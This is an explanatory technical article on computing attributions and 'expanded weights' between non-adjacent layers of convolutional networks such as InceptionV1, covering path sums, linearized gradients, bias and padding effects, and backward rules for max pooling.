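# Attribution between non-adjacent layers of convolutional networks with modified gradients

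## Why the kernels of one layer do not show the whole connection

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing its pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. The last layer outputs scores for classes such as "Labrador retriever", and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training determines what the hidden layers compute, and nobody decides beforehand what any number in them should represent. Attribution techniques explain one number in the network by the earlier numbers it depends on. Much of the work on attribution links class scores to pixels. Attribution between hidden layers links, for example, a unit that responds to circles to the earlier units for short curves that feed into it.

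The network's weights directly describe the connections between units in adjacent layers, but when other layers lie in between, no stored weight describes the connection and researchers have to calculate it. They mostly use a gradient, the rate at which the later unit's value changes with the earlier unit's. An ordinary gradient varies from image to image, and it can be zero or noisy on an image even when the two units are strongly connected. Researchers therefore often change the rules for computing it, which produces a modified gradient.

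### What a convolutional layer computes

The output of a convolutional layer is a block of numbers with three axes, two for position in the image and one for the channel. A channel is the map that one learned filter produces when the network applies it at every position, and a unit is one channel at one position. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe the weights between two such layers as a four-dimensional array whose axes are relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. The kernel joining one input channel to one output channel is a small two-dimensional grid of these weights, perhaps 3×3 or 5×5.

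For a unit in output channel o at position (x, y), the network computes

z_o(x, y) = b_o + Σ W[dx, dy, i, o] · a_i(x + dx, y + dy)

The sum runs over every input channel i and every offset (dx, dy) inside the kernel. a_i is the activation of input channel i, W is the weight array, and b_o is the bias, a constant that training sets for each output channel. Because the positions in W are relative, the same weights apply everywhere in the image. Activity at an offset pushes the later unit up if the weight there is positive and down if it is negative.

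Such grids can be surprisingly easy to read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the 5×5 weights between an early curve detector and a more sophisticated one in the same orientation. The positive weights lay along the arc of a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. For early detectors in the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc were negative. The later unit thus adds up evidence for a short tangent segment at each point of a longer curve.

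That reading depends on knowing what each channel responds to. Feature visualization is a common aid. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* traces the method to Erhan. Voss and colleagues compare the resulting pictures to variable names in a program.

The rectifier, or ReLU, follows the weighted sum. It leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. A unit whose sum is well below zero is off, so small changes in its inputs have no effect on later layers through that unit. Some layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel. The stride is the step by which a kernel or window moves across the grid. With a stride of 2, the output has half the height and width of the input.

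The early part of InceptionV1, the network in which researchers have studied most of these connections by hand, contains all of these operations. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, and it set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet image recognition contest. The layer names below come from later work.

| Layer | Operation | Output (height × width × channels) |
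|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112×64 |
| (pooling) | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56×64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56×64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56×192 |
| (pooling) | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 28×28×192 |
| mixed3a | four parallel branches | 28×28×256 |
| mixed3b | four parallel branches | 28×28×480 |

A unit's receptive field is the region of an earlier layer, or of the image, that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the rule for how it grows. If the field is r positions wide at the output of a layer with kernel size k and stride s, it is s·r + (k − s) positions wide at that layer's input. A mixed3b unit with a 5×5 kernel takes input from 5×5 positions of mixed3a. Another 5×5 kernel inside mixed3a widens the field to 9×9, and the pooling step before it widens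 the field to 19×19, since 2·9 + 1 = 19. The unit can therefore depend on 19×19 positions in each of the 192 channels of conv2d2, or 69,312 units. Most of them probably have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within a receptive field has a roughly Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical region.

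### Two layers with no kernel in common

Take the smallest case that shows the difficulty, with an early unit x, two middle units m₁ and m₂, and a late unit z:

```
x --(+2)--> m1 --(+3)--> z
x --(-1)--> m2 --(+4)--> z
```

One weight array holds the +2 and the −1, and the next holds the +3 and the +4. Neither has an entry for the pair x and z, although x influences z. If both middle units are on, raising x by a small amount h raises m₁ by 2h and lowers m₂ by h, so z changes by 6h − 4h = 2h and the gradient is 2. If only m₁ is on, the gradient is 6. If only m₂ is on, it is −4, and if both are off, it is zero. The size and sign of the gradient therefore depend on which units are on for a given image, even though the weights are fixed.

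The general rule has the same form. The chain rule, as the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives* puts it, sums the effect that a quantity has through each of the quantities computed directly from it. Apply the rule at every layer, multiply out, and the gradient becomes a sum over paths:

∂z/∂x = Σ over paths from x to z of Π over steps of (weight × local slope)

The local slope of a rectifier is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives this expansion for a feedforward network of any depth.

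In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved a matching statement about the units' values for a class of networks that includes biases, convolutions, max pooling and the Inception design. In their formula, each path has a product of weights that is the same for every image and a switch that depends on the image. A path is open only if every rectifier on it is on and it runs through the largest value in each max-pooling window. As long as no switch changes, the network is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant), as *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also notes.

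This split helps sort the methods, since many differ mainly in what they substitute for the switches. Expanded weights use one fixed setting for all images, while local effective weights keep the setting that a single image produced.

A sum over paths can also hide strong paths that cancel each other. Liu and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and picked out a first-layer unit that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The unit influenced that score through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. The excitatory and inhibitory paths were about as strong as in cases where the unit had a large net effect, but they nearly cancelled. In a three-layer convolutional model of the mouse retina, by contrast, just three of the 256 pairs of channels that carry a cell's response together gave a pattern that correlated at 0.95 with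 the cell's receptive field at the moment studied.

### Bottlenecks and branches in InceptionV1

The layers mixed3a and mixed3b are Inception modules, which send their input through four parallel branches and stack the resulting channels into one output. The first branch is a 1×1 convolution. The second and third use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then apply a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution, respectively. The fourth is max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution. In mixed3a, the branches produce 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

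The reducing convolutions, called bottleneck layers, exist to save computation. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, 192 channels shrink to 16 and then expand to 32. A 5×5 convolution straight from 192 channels to 32 would need 153,600 weights. The bottleneck version needs 15,872, about a tenth as many. In mixed3b, the same branch goes from 256 channels to 32 and then to 96. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) explains that little is lost because nearby activations in a vision network tend to be highly correlated, so the network can compress them before combining them over a larger area.

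This saving makes the network harder to understand, and Szegedy and colleagues themselves remarked that compressed information is harder to model. Voss and colleagues report that bottleneck units are often polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. Voss and colleagues therefore often prefer to skip the bottleneck and relate a unit to the wider layer before the bottleneck.

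The 5×5 curve-detector weights described earlier already involve such a jump. No single array in InceptionV1 stores them. Olah and colleagues computed them by multiplying the 1×1 bottleneck weights with the weights of the larger convolution after it, and they acknowledge that this ignores one rectifier. So even between mixed3a and mixed3b, which people usually treat as adjacent layers, researchers have to compute some of the weights.

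The branches multiply the number of routes one layer further back. A channel of conv2d2 can reach a mixed3b unit in the 5×5 branch through any of the 256 channels of mixed3a. It reaches those channels through only a 1×1 convolution, through one of 96 or 16 bottleneck channels, or through a second max pooling. Each route then passes through one of the 32 bottleneck channels in mixed3b's 5×5 branch. With the channel numbers from Szegedy and colleagues, this gives (64 + 128·96 + 32·16 + 32) × 32 = 412,672 routes, counting only the sequences of channels and not the many positions each could pass through. That is too many to read one at a time, but a gradient adds them all up in a single backward pass.

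### Wiring, sensitivity and contribution

The strength of the connection between two units can mean at least three things, and each has a different value in the toy network. Suppose m₁ receives 2x + 0.1 and m₂ receives −x + 0.3, where the constants stand for all their other inputs, and x is 0.5 on some image. Then m₁ is 1.1, m₂ is off, and z is 3.3.

A question about the connection between x and z may concern wiring, sensitivity or contribution. Wiring depends only on the weights. With the rectifiers left out, it is 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 for any image. Sensitivity is how fast z would change on this image if x changed slightly. Only the path through m₁ is open, so the sensitivity is 6. Contribution is how much of z's value on this image is due to x. The usual estimate multiplies the activation of x by the sensitivity, which gives 0.5 × 6 = 3. On another image, with x at zero and the constants unchanged,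 both middle units are on. The wiring is still 2 and the sensitivity is now 2, but the contribution is zero because x is zero.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the gradient, which describes what would change the network's behaviour, from attribution, which describes what caused the behaviour it showed. It estimates attribution as activation times gradient. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same product to define the link between two features. *FaCT* (2025) reports contributions between hidden layers as shares. For example, an early "Curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "Wheel" concept.

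The estimate of 3 assumes that the slope at x = 0.5 holds down to zero, but m₂ becomes active once x falls below 0.3, which changes the slope. Setting x to zero and rerunning the toy network lowers z from 3.3 to 1.5, a change of 1.8. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) measures influence in the same way, by setting one neuron to zero and recording the change in a neuron of the next layer. Liu and colleagues keep the gradient but integrate it along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, so that the contributions of all paths add up to the change in the output. In the toy network, as x alone moves from zero to 0.5, the slope is 2 for the first 0.3 and 6 for the remaining 0.2, so the integral is also 1.8.

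Treating the weights between two units as a measure of how much one contributes to the other can lead to circuits that no image activates. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread describe this problem in language models, where large computed weights, which they call interference weights, can join two components that never interact on real data.

### From attribution to reading weights

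*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made attribution between hidden layers a practical tool. Its interface to GoogLeNet let a user select a channel and see which channels in lower layers had contributed most to it and which higher ones it supported. Feature visualizations labeled the channels, and the paper suggests that the results would have been unclear without them. It also says that any attribution technique would have served its purpose, and that there was reason to think none of the existing ones was quite right. GoogLeNet's strided max pooling filled the gradient with noise and checkerboard patterns, so for maps over positions the method divided each pooling window's gradient among its inputs in proportion to their activations.

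Chris Olah, who worked on that article, began studying how units arise from their weights the same year. This work led to the Circuits series in the journal Distill. The first article, *Zoom In* (March 2020), claimed that one can read meaningful algorithms off the weights of a trained network. Its glossary defined a circuit as a graph with edges only between adjacent layers. That definition was too narrow for *Visualizing Weights* (February 2021), which discussed interactions between units in non-adjacent layers and called the product of the weights of the layers in between "expanded weights".

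## Multiplying weights through the layers between

Expanded weights are a product of weight arrays, and such a product cannot express the rectifiers and pooling steps between a network's layers. Voss and colleagues therefore either leave these operations out or replace each with the closest linear one. The resulting stack of convolutions is entirely linear and equivalent to a single convolution, so expanded weights have the same form as the weights between adjacent layers, with one small grid for each pair of channels. Each grid is the same for every image and, away from the borders, for every position.

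### Two convolutions written as one

Take an early layer x, an intermediate layer h and a later layer z, with two convolutions and no rectifier between them. One spatial dimension is enough for the derivation. In an image, every position and offset becomes a pair of numbers and the algebra stays the same. The first convolution has kernels W and stride s, the second has kernels V and stride t, and B and C are the biases:

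h_m(p) = B_m + Σ W[m, in, a] · x_in(s·p + a), summed over in and a

z_out(q) = C_out + Σ V[out, m, b] · h_m(t·q + b), summed over m and b

Here a and b are offsets inside the two kernels, counted from zero. Neighbouring units of h take their input from parts of x that lie s positions apart, so an offset of b in the second kernel corresponds to a shift of s·b in the early layer. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that z_out(q) depends on x_in(s·t·q + s·b + a) with the weight V[out, m, b] · W[m, in, a].

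Different pairs of a and b can land on the same early unit. Let d = s·b + a be the total offset. Collecting every term with the same d gives the expanded weight:

E[out, in, d] = Σ V[out, m, b] · W[m, in, d − s·b], summed over m and b

W counts as zero wherever d − s·b falls outside its kernel. The right-hand side does not depend on q, so the same weights apply at every position and the result is a convolution.

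With kernels k1 and k2 positions wide, a runs from 0 to k1 − 1 and b from 0 to k2 − 1, so d runs from 0 to (k1 − 1) + s(k2 − 1). The expanded kernel is therefore k1 + s(k2 − 1) positions wide. It moves across the early layer in steps of s·t, but the second stride, t, does not affect its weights.

Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*, derive this result for networks with one filter per layer, which they study because such networks are easier to analyse than those with rectifiers. Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026), in *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks*, restate the width for a stack of any depth:

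k = k1 + (k2 − 1)·s1 + (k3 − 1)·s1·s2 + …

The widest route from conv2d2 to a mixed3b unit passes through a 3×3 pooling with stride 2 and then two 5×5 convolutions. The 1×1 bottlenecks add no width. The formula gives 3 + 4·2 + 4·2 = 19, the same as the receptive field worked out earlier.

### A small example

Let the first kernel be [1, 2, 1], which blurs its input slightly, and the second [1, 0, −1], which subtracts one neighbour from the other. Both have stride 1. Each entry of the second kernel places a scaled copy of the first, one position further along each time:

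```
b = 0, weight +1:    1   2   1   0   0
b = 1, weight  0:    0   0   0   0   0
b = 2, weight -1:    0   0  -1  -2  -1
sum:                 1   2   0  -2  -1
```

The expanded kernel is [1, 2, 0, −2, −1], which responds to a difference between the left and right of a five-position window. The zero in the middle is the sum of two path strengths, +1 and −1.

If the first convolution has stride 2 instead, the copies start two positions apart and overlap less. The expanded kernel is then [1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1], and its width is 3 + 2·2 = 7.

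Kohn and colleagues treat the entries of a kernel as the coefficients of a polynomial, so composing two convolutions multiplies their polynomials. At stride 1, the kernels (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) give (1 + 2x + x²)(1 − x²) = 1 + 2x − 2x³ − x⁴, so the combined kernel is (1, 2, 0, −2, −1). A stride of 2 in the first layer doubles the exponents in the second polynomial, which becomes 1 − x⁴.

Now add a second intermediate channel, which reads the same early channel with the kernel [1, 1, 1] and feeds the same later channel with [0, 2, 0]. On its own, it would give an expanded kernel of [0, 2, 2, 2, 0]. The later unit adds up what it receives from both intermediate channels, so the two expanded kernels add as well:

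[1, 2, 0, −2, −1] + [0, 2, 2, 2, 0] = [1, 4, 2, 0, −1]

The fourth entry is now zero, although each intermediate channel alone has a path of strength 2 there.

Extra channels also allow kernels that a single channel cannot produce. Kohn and colleagues show that two filters of width 2 in sequence can produce a kernel [A, B, C] only if B² is at least 4AC, which rules out [1, 0, 1]. Two intermediate channels can produce it, with one supplying the left-hand 1 and the other the right-hand 1.

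### Computing expanded weights with a gradient

Multiplying the arrays by hand gets tedious in a network with branches, so Voss and colleagues generally take a gradient through a linearized version of the model instead.

1. Copy the network with its trained weights. Remove the rectifiers and put a linear operation in place of each max pooling. Average pooling is one candidate, and the choice affects the result.
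2. Run the copy on any input, such as a blank image.
3. Pick a channel in the later layer and a position near the middle of its grid. The value there is a single number, z.
4. Backpropagate from z alone, with a gradient of 1 at the chosen unit and 0 at every other unit of its layer.
5. Read the gradient at the earlier layer. Its entry for channel "in" at position p is E[out, in, p − s·t·q], where q is the position chosen in step 3 and s·t is the combined stride.
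6. Crop the window given by the width formula, and repeat for any other later channel of interest.

In the small example with one intermediate channel, the first backward step gives three intermediate units gradients of 1, 0 and −1. The next step spreads each unit's gradient over three early positions in the proportions 1, 2, 1. Adding the shares where they overlap again gives [1, 2, 0, −2, −1].

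A single backward pass gives the weights from all the earlier channels. Voss and colleagues also find the method convenient for unfamiliar models, because researchers don't have to find out how a particular program stores its weights. Their article has companion notebooks for TensorFlow and PyTorch.

One can also leave the forward pass unchanged and modify only the backward rule, so that each rectifier passes the gradient back as if its slope were 1 and each pooling step uses its linear substitute. This gives the same values, because the backward pass through a convolution uses its weights and not its activations.

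This also explains why the image has no influence on the gradient. The image affects the sum over paths given earlier only through the local slopes of the rectifiers and the choices made by max pooling. Once fixed linear operations replace the rectifiers and max pooling, every path has a fixed strength. An easy test of the code is to compare the gradients for two unrelated images. If they differ by more than rounding error, some non-linear operation is still in the copy.

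### Biases and borders

An intermediate bias B_m shifts the later unit by a fixed amount, B_m times the sum of V[out, m, b] over all offsets b, so this shift has zero derivative with respect to the early layer. In the real network, however, biases help determine which rectifiers are on. A channel with a large negative bias may fire on only one image in a thousand, but its paths count just as much in the expanded weights as those of a channel that is always on.

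Engineers need the bias terms when they merge layers to make a network faster. In *Diverse Branch Block*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a network with several linear branches in place of a single convolution, then merge the branches into one convolution before using the network. The merge uses the same algebra as expanded weights, but it reproduces the network's outputs exactly because the merged block contains no rectifiers. The extra branches raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.9 percentage points without slowing the merged network.

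Zero padding causes trouble at the borders. Many convolutions surround their input with zeros so that the output keeps its size. Suppose both convolutions in the small example do this, with their kernels centred. The unit at the left edge of the later layer is then

z_0 = 0 − h_1 = −x_0 − 2x_1 − x_2

Cutting off the left part of the expanded kernel would have given 0·x_0 − 2x_1 − x_2. The two results have different coefficients for x_0 because, in the interior, a path with strength +1 cancels one with strength −1. At the edge, the positive path would have to run through an intermediate unit beyond the border, where there is only a padded zero, so the negative path is not cancelled.

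Kohn and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming no padding. In practice, researchers choose a central position far enough from the border that all the paths exist. Deep in a network the grid may be too small for that, but convolutions work on inputs of any size, so researchers can use a larger blank image.

Padding can make a merged layer's output wrong even when the expanded weights are correct. When a 1×1 convolution comes before a padded 3×3 one, the merged kernel behaves as if the first layer's bias extended past the border, but the original 3×3 convolution has zeros there. Ding and colleagues fix this by padding with the bias value or by moving the padding in front of the first convolution. *RepSR* (2022), a method for networks that increase image resolution, avoids the problem by putting the 3×3 convolution first.

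### Branches, skip connections and normalization

For an Inception module, the sum over m in the formula for E covers the channels of all four branches, each with its own kernel size. Ding and colleagues point out that a small kernel is the same as a larger one with zeros around it, so kernels of different sizes can be lined up at their centres and added. For example, the paths from a 5×5 kernel in mixed3b back to the pooled input of mixed3a cover different areas depending on the branch of mixed3a they pass through. They cover 5×5 positions through the 1×1 branch, 7×7 through the 3×3 branch and 9×9 through the 5×5 branch, and all of them add up in one 9×9 grid.

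Average pooling over K×K positions is also a convolution. Its kernel connects each channel to itself with a weight of 1/K² at every offset, and to the other channels with a weight of zero. If average pooling replaces max pooling, each pooling step becomes another array in the product.

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a block's input to its output. *RepSR* merges it by adding 1 at the centre of the kernel that joins each channel to itself. If F1 and F2 are the linearized versions of two successive blocks and I is the operation that leaves its input unchanged, the whole stack is

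(I + F2)(I + F1) = I + F1 + F2 + F2·F1

The expanded weights contain one path that skips both blocks, two that pass through one block each, and one that passes through both. The backward pass adds up these four paths without special handling.

Batch normalization rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. A finished network uses stored values instead, so the operation is linear apart from a constant. The operation then amounts to multiplying each output channel's kernel by g/σ, where g is a learned scale and σ is the stored standard deviation, and adjusting the bias. A network left in training mode still uses batch statistics, so its gradient depends on the images.

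### If the units in between had fired

The algebra above is exact for the linearized network, but it is harder to tell how well it describes the real one. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) used expanded weights in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* to trace units in mixed3a back to conv2d2 and conv2d1. They acknowledge in a footnote that removing the non-linearities approximates the model's behaviour rather poorly, but defend the result as a reasonable guide to counterfactual influence, meaning the effect on later units if the units in between had fired.

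The toy network from the previous section illustrates both points. Its middle units are m₁ = 2x + 0.1 and m₂ = −x + 0.3 before their rectifiers, and the late unit is z = 3m₁ + 4m₂. At x = 0.5, the rectifier sets m₂ to 0, and z is 3.3. The linearized network keeps m₂ at −0.2, so it incorrectly predicts that z is 2.5. But when x is between 0 and 0.3, both middle units are on, and z rises with x at a rate of 2, which is the expanded weight.

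So, setting pooling aside, the expanded weight is the true gradient in one case, when every intermediate unit is on. In that case the counterfactual reading is exact, but only for changes too small to switch any of those units off.

A network may never be in that situation. Suppose two early units, x and y, feed two middle units, one computing x − y and the other y − x, each followed by a rectifier. A late unit adds their outputs to get |x − y|, so both early units affect it strongly. But the expanded weight from x is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight from y is also 0. The linear calculation would be right only if both middle units were on together, which is impossible for any values of x and y. Voss and colleagues found a similar cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

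The reading is on firmer ground when all the paths between two units have the same sign. Since a rectifier's slope is either 0 or 1, the real gradient on any image is the sum of the strengths of whichever paths are open. Let P be the sum of all the positive path strengths and N the sum of all the negative ones. Then, again leaving pooling aside,

N ≤ real gradient ≤ P, and expanded weight = P + N

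In the toy network, P is 6 and N is −4. The gradient is −4 when only m₂ is on, 2 when both middle units are on and 6 when only m₁ is on, so it always lies between N and P. If N is zero, the real gradient lies between zero and the expanded weight. If P and N are both large in magnitude, the expanded weight gives very little information about the gradient for any particular image.

One extra backward pass is enough to find P and N. Replacing every weight in the linearized network with its absolute value makes the gradient A = P − N, the total strength of all paths regardless of sign, so P = (A + E)/2 and N = (E − A)/2. For the kernel [1, 2, 0, −2, −1], A is [1, 2, 2, 2, 1], which gives P = [1, 2, 1, 0, 0] and N = [0, 0, −1, −2, −1]. The middle entry has an influence of up to 1 in either direction.

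### Positive and negative influences

In the same footnote, Schubert and colleagues add that they treat positive and negative influences separately. They do not explain how, and one could make the split in two places.

The simpler option is to compute the expanded weights first and then separate the positive entries from the negative ones. This suits the way they summarize the weights, which is a one-sided version of non-negative matrix factorization. The standard method approximates a large table of numbers as a product of smaller tables without negative entries. The one-sided version groups the earlier channels using only positive amounts, but allows each group's spatial map to have both signs. The map can then show that a group of channels excites a unit from one side and inhibits it from the other, where a plain average over positions might be near zero. But splitting at this stage cannot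 recover paths that have already cancelled within a single entry.

Splitting the paths before adding them, as P and N do, keeps that information but still mixes two different mechanisms. A path is positive if the early unit excites an intermediate unit that excites the later one, or if it inhibits an intermediate unit that inhibits the later one. In the first case, the early unit can switch on an intermediate unit that was off, but in the second it can have an effect only when something else has already switched the intermediate unit on.

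Diederen and colleagues note that in a linear network, multiplying one filter by a constant and dividing another by the same constant leaves the composed filter unchanged. With rectifiers, a positive constant is also harmless if the bias scales with the filter. A hidden channel that is ten times larger, with outgoing weights ten times smaller, has the same effect, so expanded weights conveniently ignore the difference. A constant of −1 also leaves the composed filter unchanged, but the intermediate unit now fires exactly when it used to be silent. Expanded weights lose this distinction, so two networks with identical expanded weights can behave in opposite ways.

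Treating every rectifier as if its slope were 1 also affects how paths compare with one another. If an intermediate unit's weighted sums are spread evenly around zero, the best-fitting straight line through the rectifier has a slope of ½. In a plain stack of layers, switching from 1 to ½ would shrink all the expanded weights equally, but InceptionV1 has branches with different numbers of rectifiers. From conv2d2 to a mixed3b unit in the 5×5 branch, paths through mixed3a's 1×1 branch pass through two intermediate rectifiers, while those through its 5×5 branch pass through three. With a slope of ½, the weights of the first group would shrink to a quarter of their size and those of the second to an eighth. A slope of 1 is right for working out what happens if the units fire, but it is less suitable for estimating which branch matters more on typical images, where many units don't fire.

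### When the linear calculation is exact and still misleads

Multiplied-out weights can mislead even where there are no rectifiers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined a one-layer language model in which some routes from input to output are purely linear. On those routes the multiplied-out weights, which they call virtual weights, are exactly what the model uses. The largest weight on the direct route from the input token "IN" pushes the model towards predicting "utions" as the next piece of text. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight only made predictions worse. Other routes usually outweighed it, and its measured effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

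The cause seems to be compression. The model has to pass thousands of possible tokens and features through a layer of 256 numbers, so it cannot set each connection independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the effect in a small model trained to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the multiplied weights also joined unrelated features. A second model trained from a different random start had the same useful connections but different accidental ones. They also built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to study the case where useful and accidental weights overlap in size, so no simple cutoff can separate them.

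InceptionV1's bottlenecks compress channels in a similar way. The 5×5 branch of mixed3a has 32 × 192 = 6,144 expanded weights at each of its 25 offsets, all computed through the same 16 intermediate channels. Some of these weights may well be accidents of this kind, though the evidence so far comes from language models and toy models.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether a virtual weight's size is a good guide to its importance. They removed virtual weights in order, starting with those that had the least effect on the model's output over real text. Removing 70% of them raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3. Removing the same share of weights by size, smallest first, raised the error far more. For a convolutional network, the comparable check on a large expanded weight is to look for images on which the earlier unit and the units in between are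 active together.

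## Passing gradients through max pooling and strides

A rectifier acts on one unit at a time, but max pooling outputs the largest of several activations, so it needs its own backward rule. If a pooling window holds the activations 4, 3, 1 and 0, the output is 4. Raising the 4 slightly raises the output by the same amount, and small changes to the other three have no effect. The ordinary gradient is therefore 1 for the unit with the largest activation and 0 for the rest.

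This is right for small changes, but it gives an odd picture of influence. Activation times gradient assigns the largest unit a contribution of 4, yet setting that unit to zero lowers the output only to 3, because the max then selects the next largest unit. The gradient also jumps between positions. If the 3 rises to 4.1, the entire gradient moves to that unit, although the output has grown by only 0.1. On a map over positions, such jumps look like noise, with large values scattered among zeros.

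### Three rules on one window

The two main alternatives share the gradient out. Average pooling divides it evenly, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* divides it in proportion to activation. With an incoming gradient of 1, the window above gives:

| Rule | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Sum of contributions | Gradient if all four are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max pooling | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | usually 1 at one position |
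| Average pooling | 0.25 each | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 0.25 each |
| Proportional to activation | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125, 0 | 2, 1.125, 0.125, 0 | 3.25 | undefined (0/0) |

All three rules conserve the gradient, which adds up to 1 as long as some activation is above zero. Only the ordinary rule also conserves the pooled value, since its contributions add up to 4. Under average pooling, the contributions add up to the window's mean. Under the proportional rule, they add up to (16 + 9 + 1)/8 = 3.25, because each activation determines its share of the gradient and is then multiplied by that share.

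Average pooling has a statistical justification. If every position in a window is equally likely to hold the largest value, the ordinary gradient averages to an even split over many images. The proportional rule uses the activations from a single image, and its shares change smoothly with them. For activations of 4, 3 and 1, raising the 3 to 4.1 moves the shares from 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 to about 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11.

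Windows full of zeros are common after a rectifier. Every contribution from such a window is zero whatever the rule, but the gradient still matters to anyone who wants effective weights. All four units tie for the largest value, so the ordinary derivative does not exist, and software typically picks one of them. The proportional rule needs a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, a post on the PyTorch forum, contains code adapted from TensorFlow that uses this smooth stand-in for the pooled value:

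avg(x²) / (0.01 + avg|x|)

For a window of four zeros, the expression's gradient is zero everywhere. For the example window, its value is about 3.23, close to the 3.25 in the table. Differentiating the expression directly does not give proportional shares, because each activation also appears in the denominator. The gradients are roughly 0.59, 0.34, −0.15 and 0, so the unit with activation 1 seems to inhibit the output. To get the shares in the table, a program has to hold each share constant while differentiating.

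Similar rules exist for methods that pass back relevance, a score that already includes the activation, instead of a gradient. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) gives all of a pooled unit's relevance to the largest input, by analogy with the ordinary gradient. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends dividing the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their activations, so that the explanation changes continuously.

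This gives different results from the proportional rule for gradients, although the two sound similar. If the pooled unit has a relevance of 4, its inputs receive 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Dividing by their activations gives each active unit the same effective weight, 0.5. This is average pooling scaled up by a factor of two, which keeps the total relevance at 4. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives a matching rule for average pooling, in which each input's relevance is its activation times a constant shared across the window.

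### Replacing the operation or only its gradient

A researcher can replace max pooling with average pooling in the network itself, or keep max pooling in the forward pass and use the averaging rule only in the backward pass. Both options give the same expanded weights, which don't depend on a particular image. The results differ, however, when the rectifiers keep the on/off states that an image gave them.

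Suppose the pooled value feeds a unit that subtracts 3 and then applies a rectifier. With max pooling, the rectifier's input is 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit is active. If only the backward rule changes to that of average pooling, the unit stays active and each of the four inputs gets a gradient of 0.25. If average pooling also replaces max pooling in the forward pass, the rectifier's input is 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit is inactive and all four gradients are zero. Replacing the forward operation changes the activations after the pooling step, and therefore which paths gradients can flow through.

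Changing only the backward rule keeps the real activations, which is an advantage when studying a single image. But the result is not the gradient of the network that produced those activations, so slightly changing an input and measuring the output is not enough to check it. Replacing the operation in the forward pass too gives a network with an ordinary gradient, and its accuracy shows how much it differs from the original.

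The proportional rule's shares depend on activations, so it works only as a backward rule applied to a specific image. If the rectifiers were removed from the forward pass, activations could be negative, and the shares might then be negative or very large. The companion notebook for Lucid, the software library behind *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, imports a tool for overriding gradients. The expanded weights in *Visualizing Weights* require a linear operation, so they can't use max pooling or activation-dependent shares.

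Using a blank image does not avoid this problem. Away from the borders, each channel is constant across positions, so all the units in a pooling window tie. Software that always picks the first unit sends every path through the same corner of its window, which shifts the resulting weights to one side. The proportional rule works better here because it gives equal positive activations equal shares, as average pooling does. If the activations are all zero, the shares are undefined.

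### How overlap makes a checkerboard

A stride larger than 1 adds a regular pattern to the irregular noise from max pooling. Consider pooling windows three positions wide that move in steps of two, as in the main pooling steps of InceptionV1, but in one dimension:

```
position:    0  1  2  3  4  5  6
window A:    x  x  x
window B:          x  x  x
window C:                x  x  x
windows:     1  1  2  1  2  1  1
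```

Away from the ends, positions alternate between belonging to one window and belonging to two. Under average pooling, each window passes a third of its gradient to each of its positions. If every pooled unit has a gradient of 1, the gradients at these positions alternate between 1/3 and 2/3. In two dimensions the patterns along the two axes multiply, so the gradients range from 1/9 to 4/9. Average pooling therefore removes the noise caused by passing each window's gradient only to its maximum, but it leaves a checkerboard pattern.

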